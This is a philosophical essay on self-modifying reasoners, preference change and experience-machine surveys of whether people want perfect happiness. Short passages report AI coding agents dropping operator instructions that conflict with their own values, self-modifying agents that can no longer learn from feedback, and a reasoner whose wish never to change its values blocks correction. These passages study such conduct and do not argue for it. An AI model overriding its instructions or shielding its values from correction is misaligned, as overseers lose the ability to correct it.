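A different offer could make Mira actually unhappy. Suppose the patron will save her friend's life if she comes to want to be unhappy next Tuesday. The smallest change that meets the condition is to want unhappiness on that day only. On Tuesday she wants to be unhappy, so she pours away her beer and is miserable. By her earlier values, she has lost 25 units of happiness and gained something worth 400.

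But MacIntosh's argument gives a reasoner no reason to change its preferences if it already has everything it wants and will keep it. On his view, it is rational for a reasoner to keep its preferences unless different ones would do more to bring about what it now wants. If Mira's beer, peanuts and weather are secure, no other preferences could do more for her. The patron can tempt her only if she wants something else, such as more happiness or her friend's safety.

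Kavka objected that changing one's preferences in this way is a kind of corruption. You might have good reason to arrange the change, as you might arrange for a machine to act for you, but your later actions are irrational by your original standards. MacIntosh replied that changing was rational by those same standards, and that once you have changed, you act rationally by your new ones.

Kavka also doubted that we would care whether such preferences were satisfied, since they would not rest on anything good about the things preferred. MacIntosh answers that a basic preference doesn't need a justification. Someone born with a taste for chocolate cares about getting it even if they can't say why they should, so an unjustified preference can matter to the person who has it. It is less clear that people could keep a preference while remembering that they adopted it for a payment.

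MacIntosh accepts that some people may be unable to change their preferences just by seeing that the change would help. They might need hypnotherapy or a pill, and the drawbacks of these treatments would count against changing. A reasoner that can edit its own desires directly does not have this problem.

### Becoming content by editing one's wants

Suppose Mira's beer is warm and she can't get a cold one. She could delete her desire for a cold beer, or replace it with a desire for a warm one. Either change would make her content. It seems that any reasoner could easily become content this way.

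MacIntosh's argument gives someone who wants a cold beer no reason to delete that desire, because deleting it would not get her one. He distinguishes his view from stoicism, by which he means limiting one's desires to what one can get, since his reasoner changes its values to change the world.

The disagreement is about what a rational person aims at. MacIntosh thinks they aim at *satisfaction*, meaning that what they want now comes about, whether or not they still want it by then. A stoic aims at getting things *while* wanting them, and so has a reason to want only what is easy to get. MacIntosh objects that the stoic's aim would make it irrational to buy life insurance for one's family, since the dead no longer want their families to be safe.

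He also rejects the reply that we must take our future desires into account. Suppose he now wants to spend his money on films, but knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If both desires had equal authority, he would have to prefer the films to the house and the house to the films. Weighing the two desires against each other would avoid this inconsistency, but we would still need a reason why someone who doesn't now care about their future desires must give them any weight.

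Mira does have a reason to edit her desires if she wants all her *first-order* desires to be satisfied. Suppose she wants this with intensity 8 and wants a cold beer with intensity 5. If she leaves her desires alone, she has some chance *p* of getting a cold beer, which would satisfy both desires, so this option is worth 13*p*. If she deletes her desire for beer, she gets 8 for certain but no longer looks for one. So she should delete it if *p* is below 8/13, or about 62 percent.

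A reasoner that wanted only to have its first-order desires satisfied would lose nothing by deleting them all. Mira's desires for particular things stop her from becoming content this way.

Whether the edit would make her better off is a separate question. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that a desire theorist can assign value either to the thing a person wants or to the combination of wanting it and having it. If the combination has value, Mira can create more value by adding desires that are easy to satisfy. If the thing itself has value, it is less clear that she gains anything, because she still has the same warm beer.

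### Goals that refer to the reasoner

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's utility function depends only on what happens in the world, not on how the agent has modified itself. Desires about one's own desires break this assumption.

Suppose Mira's only goal is to have whatever she wants tomorrow satisfied. Like a realistic agent, she judges every change by her present goal and predicts its effects perfectly. Her best plan is to make herself want something trivial tomorrow, such as for 2 + 2 to equal 4, so she behaves much like a hedonistic agent. A reasoner that judges the future by its present values will preserve its other desires only if it now values more than getting whatever it wants.

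If she instead wants to be *discontented* tomorrow, she only has to make herself want something impossible, such as a glass that is both round and square. She will still have her beer, her peanuts and her warm weather, and the unsatisfied desire may not bother her at all. So a reasoner that can rewrite itself can become discontented without feeling unhappy.

Mira might also want her desires never to change. If this desire were strong enough, she would turn down the patron's offer of 25 units a day. MacIntosh accepts that such a person would be right to refuse, because changing her desires would not serve what she most wants. But such a desire would also stop her from correcting any mistakes in what she wants.

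### Reflection that settles in the wrong place

A reasoner whose values conflict has to revise them. Suppose Mira values both her happiness and the truth, and suspects that a friend is deceiving her. She might keep revising her values until they are consistent and she no longer wants to change them.

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong warns that such a test is self-referential. Mira judges her final values by those same values, and the values she started with play no part. Many different sets of values could pass. She would pass if she cared only about happiness and never investigated her friend, but also if she cared only about the truth and was miserable.

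Armstrong adds that errors tend to make the process stop too early. Balancing two values is hard, and dropping one makes consistency much easier. Once Mira has dropped a value, her remaining values are unlikely to lead her to restore it. She could lose her concern for happiness this way through one night of bad reasoning, and the process would then stop there.

One possible safeguard is to keep the revised values close to the original ones. A commenter on the post suggests another: forbidding revisions that make a person's values simpler. Someone else replies that it can be hard to tell greater consistency from simplicity. If a person drops a rule that people of different races deserve different treatment, their morality becomes simpler, but few of us would call that a loss.

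We could also ask whether the reasoner approves of the change afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a similar condition in its account of how AI systems should influence people's preferences, which is whether people, judging by the preferences they end up with, still endorse how they came to have them. This condition can catch changes that people come to regret. But on its own it would allow Mira's rewrite, because afterwards she is glad to be unhappy and sees nothing to revise.

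Some changes also make later correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a self-modifying agent can improve its current performance in ways that leave it unable to generalise from feedback. The supplement from *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that is not attached to its curiosity and might replace it with explicit calculations of what is worth finding out. If Mira deleted her curiosity about her friend, she might feel better today, but she would be less likely to discover that she had made a mistake.

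### Goals that do not survive inspection

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary good planning could lead a reasoner to abandon a goal. Plans have levels. Mira wants to be happy, so she decides to spend the evening on the terrace, where she orders a beer as part of that plan. If the bar has run out, she should go back a level and think again. A good planner does this whenever rethinking some level of the plan would change what it does next. If a reasoner applies this habit at every level, it will eventually examine its highest goals. It might then abandon any goal it would reject on inspection, even one it has pursued reliably for years.

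Lucassen and colleagues looked for signs of this in two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started the models on quadratic equations with a method chosen to fail. They then compared the point at which each model switched methods with the point at which it would have recommended switching if interrupted and asked. The two points roughly matched for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. However, different wordings of the question produced quite different answers.

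In another test, the models compared pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Sometimes their choices formed a cycle, in which they preferred one card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, but GPT-3.5 sometimes did not.

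This is weak evidence about final goals. Cards are a means to winning a game, so a cycle among them is a mistake by the player's own standards. Correcting it is much more like deciding that the terrace is too windy than deciding not to be happy.

More recent evidence suggests that strongly held values last longer than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models that write software. The models readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but were more resistant to pressure to abandon those values. Violations tended to become more common as a task went on. The study bears only indirectly on Mira, because the models were responding to outside pressure, not choosing how to rewrite themselves. If she is similar, her happiness is more likely to last as one of her strongest values than as a rule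 someone else gave her.

Whether the reasoner would reject happiness after examining it depends on why she wants it. If she wants it only because she thinks it makes her a better friend, she may give it up on discovering that it makes her complacent. If she wants it for its own sake and it conflicts with nothing else she values, she will find no reason to give it up.

People often come to value new things, rather than just finding better ways to get what they already wanted. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the examples of someone who grows fond of the drive to a shop after making it a hundred times, and of people who once saw nothing wrong with slavery but came to care about those who suffered under it. A reasoner whose values changed in this way might stop valuing its happiness. Everitt and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it applies only to agents that judge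 every change by the values they already have.

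## Whether people want to be perfectly happy

Several of these responses depend on what people want and value. Skow finds it hard to deny that a self-loathing man in a bar wants to be badly off, while others doubt that anyone wants this for its own sake. The argument that Mira would refuse to rewrite herself assumed that she values her happiness. Philosophers usually study such questions by imagining cases, but researchers have also asked people what they would choose.

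Whether people would accept perfect happiness is a separate question from whether anyone wants to be badly off for its own sake. Someone can turn down perfect happiness without wanting to be unhappy, just as someone can turn down a better-paid job abroad without wanting to be poorer.

### What the experience machine offers

The best-known offer of perfect happiness is the experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines scientists who could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences at a time and believe they were real. In a 1989 version, you could enter for life.

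Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And many of us want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

These are reasons to accept less happiness in return for something else. If you want to write a novel, the machine gives you the feeling of having written one, but there is no novel. You would feel happy but be discontented without knowing it, so someone who refuses the machine may want nothing more than to be content.

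Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on happiness makes a similar point with a pill. A futurist had predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them. He argues that if we valued only happiness, it would have to be the only consideration in every decision, not just the most important one. But he also thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone takes joy in it, so he doesn't want the discovery to make him miserable.

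Nozick adds in his 1989 discussion that most of us would give up some happiness to have a life that improves. Suppose the levels of happiness in three successive parts of a life are 3, 5 and 7, and in another life they are 7, 5 and 4. Someone might prefer the first life even though its total is 15 rather than 16. But they would presumably be even more pleased with 6, 8 and 10, so they accept the lower total for the sake of improvement and don't want it for its own sake.

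Nozick also doubts that we want to feel joyful all the time, because other feelings, such as being moved by a tragedy, have their own value. This comes closer to wanting some unhappiness. But we are presumably drawn to tragedy by the depth of the experience, and few of us would want the sadness if we could be moved just as deeply without it.

### Asking people about the machine

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and most do when they read his original version. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality.

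Some people refused the machine for reasons Nozick did not have in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 percent said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

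Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question. In his scenario, as described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you want to leave. Of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to leave. The figure was 13 percent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

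De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind *status quo bias*. This bias would explain why most people refuse to enter the machine and yet many refuse to leave it. The most striking result is that half of the Monaco group stayed, although leaving seems to offer them both reality and a more luxurious life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

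Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is one student. The encyclopedia cites only the 13 percent when it compares this experiment with Nozick's original, but that figure comes from the prison group. Those students were choosing between their present lives and a miserable one, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they valued reality. The group that heard nothing about their real lives is a fairer comparison.

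Preferring the life you have also isn't obviously irrational, since anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone they know. Basil Smith raised this objection and then surveyed a broader group of people in two countries, emphasising that leaving would mean starting again in reality. 71 percent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 percent in a similar version of De Brigard's survey.

### Removing the status quo

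Reversing the question does not remove status quo bias, since the machine then becomes the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid this by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent chose the machine.

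That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16 percent who chose Nozick's machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the increase into three steps. Rewording the story to remove distractions added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. The last step, which deals with the status quo most directly, accounts for less than a third of the increase. Asking about a stranger may also reduce the influence of people's attachment to their own lives, so the total effect of the status quo could be larger.

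Weijers later tested how much other people matter. In an online survey of 140 Americans, 42 percent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had decided to enter machines of their own, and 68 percent said they should accept. Part of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be a preference for the real people in it. In the survey of 140, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, although Weijers did not correct for the large number of factors tested.

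Training in philosophy does not seem to make people's answers much more reliable. In *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Philosophers who chose reality were also about as likely as other people to ignore or embellish the story's details.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) objects that Boris's life in the machine would be much more enjoyable, so someone who chooses it for him may still value reality but think the extra pleasure is worth more. Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

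According to the encyclopedia, this study is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Cosker-Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more important limitation is that even a very slight preference for reality decides the choice when the two lives are equally happy. The study shows that people value something besides happiness, but not how much happiness they would give up for it.

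| Experiment | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers: Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard: already inside, really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard: already inside, really rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers: Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland: Boris, equally happy either way | 81 people online | 10% |
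| Weijers: a place in a machine | 140 people online | 42% |
| Weijers: the same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 people online | 68% |

None of these experiments tests whether anyone wants to be unhappy. Whenever participants chose the less happy life, they also got something else, such as reality, their friends or the life they were used to. The three students who chose prison over the machine came closest to choosing misery, but they may have cared about the truth enough to put up with prison.

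### Happiness without the tank

In another study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. According to the encyclopedia, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it keeps their friends, their work and their knowledge of what is going on.

Even so, nearly half refused. They may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, like the woman who is glad to be grieving for her friend. Someone with this desire wants to be unhappy on some occasions, but only because of what has happened.

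People might enter Nozick's machine to pursue beauty or philosophy, because it provides a rich life of imaginary opportunities. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, instead offered people a machine that provides only pleasure, and found that they widely rejected it. This is good evidence that people want more than pleasure, but not that they object to pleasure, because they would have had to give up everything else to get it.

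### How happy people would choose to be

Surveys of ideal happiness do not involve machines or pills. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, including China, India, Peru, Russia and the United States. One question asked how much happiness and sadness they would choose to have in their lives, on a scale from 0 (only sadness) to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever").

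Fewer than one in ten chose 100, though more than a third chose the maximum for health. Averages for happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem were mostly between 70 and 80. Hornsey told Medical Xpress that people wanted "about 75% of a good thing" (*Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life*, 2018). In a second study, which covered 27 countries, the average across the five qualities ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico.

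Taken at face value, these answers mean that most people would turn down perfect felt happiness even if they had to give up nothing for it, but the wording of the happiness question makes this uncertain. Anyone who would want to be sad at a friend's funeral has to choose a number below 100, even if they would like to be as happy as possible the rest of the time. And someone who answers 75 is still choosing much more happiness than sadness.

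Hornsey and colleagues predicted that ideals would be more modest in what they call holistic cultures, which have traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism. In the first study, the average was 74 in these cultures and 80 in the others. They suggest three reasons:

- People in holistic cultures tend to think that good experiences can depend on bad ones. They might then accept some sadness as a means to happiness.
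- They tend to expect good and bad experiences to follow one another. They might then see little point in maximising happiness, or worry about what comes after it.
- They tend to see themselves as part of a social network. They might then find it immature or arrogant to put their own happiness first.

None of these three reasons involves wanting sadness for its own sake. But the survey included no question about why people chose their numbers, so we can't tell which of these reasons they had, or whether some had a different one.

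*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only around 15 percent set the ideal level of happiness at the maximum, while 97 percent set it at "a little happy" or higher. Ideals were higher in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD"). The correlation was 0.46, and 0.43 after the researchers adjusted for how happy people in each country were.

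So at most 3 percent set the ideal below "a little happy". This is the closest these surveys come to counting people who favour unhappiness, but it is a poor estimate, because the questionnaire measured satisfaction with life and asked how an "ideal or perfect person" would answer. Someone might think a perfect person would be dissatisfied with an unjust world, and still hope to be satisfied with their own life. Others may think satisfaction makes people lazy. Krys and colleagues mention that in Japan, being satisfied can conflict with the value of constantly improving oneself.

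About a quarter of the participants did not want to be happier, although they were below the maximum. These people may already have as much happiness as they want. Likewise, Mira could be perfectly content with moderate cheerfulness if that was all she wanted.

### Why some people avoid happiness

Some people go further and regard happiness as something to avoid. Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers reviewed the evidence for this attitude across cultures. Theirs was a review of existing work, not a new survey, so it gives no estimate of how common the attitude is. Krys and colleagues list the four beliefs that it identified:

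- Being happy makes it more likely that bad things will happen.
- Pursuing happiness makes someone a bad person.
- Being happy is bad for the happy person and for others.
- Pursuing happiness is bad for others.

The first belief is that something bad will follow happiness. Someone who holds it might turn down a week of joy because they expect a month of grief afterwards, but they would be doing so to avoid unhappiness. If they became convinced that no grief would follow, they would have no reason to refuse the joy.

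The other beliefs also give people a reason to avoid happiness. If you think happiness would make you selfish, you may choose to be less happy in order to be kind. If you could be both, you would lose nothing by being happy. Joshanloo and Weijers similarly conclude that their review gives little reason to doubt that most kinds of happiness are valuable for their own sake, although many people avoid some kinds, especially in extreme forms.

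Krys and colleagues describe several traditions that are wary of happiness for reasons like these. In Japan, people may worry that their happiness will trouble others. Some Islamic thinkers warn that happiness can distract people from the right path. Buddhists teach that craving causes suffering and that people should free themselves from desire. Someone who did this completely would have no frustrated desires, so they would be content in the sense used here. Buddhism therefore gives people a reason to stop pursuing happiness, but not to want to be discontented.

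The list omits guilt, though it is the motive in some of the philosophers' examples. The man who took a miserable job to punish himself thought he deserved to suffer, and so did Jeff, who believed that justice required his life to go badly. The surveys of ideal happiness do not ask whether people think they deserve to be happy, so their results cannot distinguish a guilty person who chose 20 out of 100 from someone who wanted sadness for its own sake.

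### A study that would separate the motives

Cosker-Rowland's design kept happiness the same and varied whether the life was real. In a better study, participants could choose between two real lives that differ only in happiness. They would have the same friends, achievements, knowledge and character in both, but would feel good most of the time in one and bad most of the time in the other.

Participants might still imagine some hidden advantage in the unhappy life. To deal with this, the researchers could add up to three statements to the story:

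1. The unhappiness would not benefit anyone or make the person better at anything.
2. Nothing bad would follow from the happiness.
3. The person has done nothing that deserves punishment.

Each statement could be included or left out, which gives eight versions, and each participant would read one at random. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 percent chose the unhappy life with none of the statements, 6 percent with only the first, and 1 percent with all three. Most of the 10 percent would then seem to have wanted unhappiness as a means, as a punishment or out of fear, and only the remaining 1 percent might want it for its own sake.

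Participants should also be able to say they have no preference. Those who chose the unhappy life could then say whether they would give up something small to get it, such as an hour of their time. This would distinguish participants who want to be unhappy from those who just don't mind it.

Researchers would need separate questions for the other two meanings of happiness. For contentment, they could ask whether people would want one of their wishes to go unfulfilled, even if they never found out which one and it made no other difference. Welfare is harder to ask about, because people disagree about what makes a life go well. Someone who says they want a bad life may only want to feel bad, so researchers would have to ask whether that person would still want their life to go badly for them if their feelings stayed the same.

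The desire may also be very rare. If one person in a thousand has it, a study with 72 participants, as in De Brigard's three groups combined, has about a 7 percent chance of including anyone who does. A study would need about 3,000 people to raise the chance to 95 percent, and the three or so with the desire would be hard to distinguish from those who had misread the question. Seven of the eight people who chose the machine in Cosker-Rowland's study had made a mistake or misunderstood the story, and they were nearly 9 percent of the sample.

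So the researchers would have to interview everyone who chose the unhappy life, and ask them again some weeks later. They could also recruit people who say they hate themselves, as the man in the bar does. But many of these people may think they deserve to suffer, so the third statement would matter most for them and might also be the hardest for them to believe.
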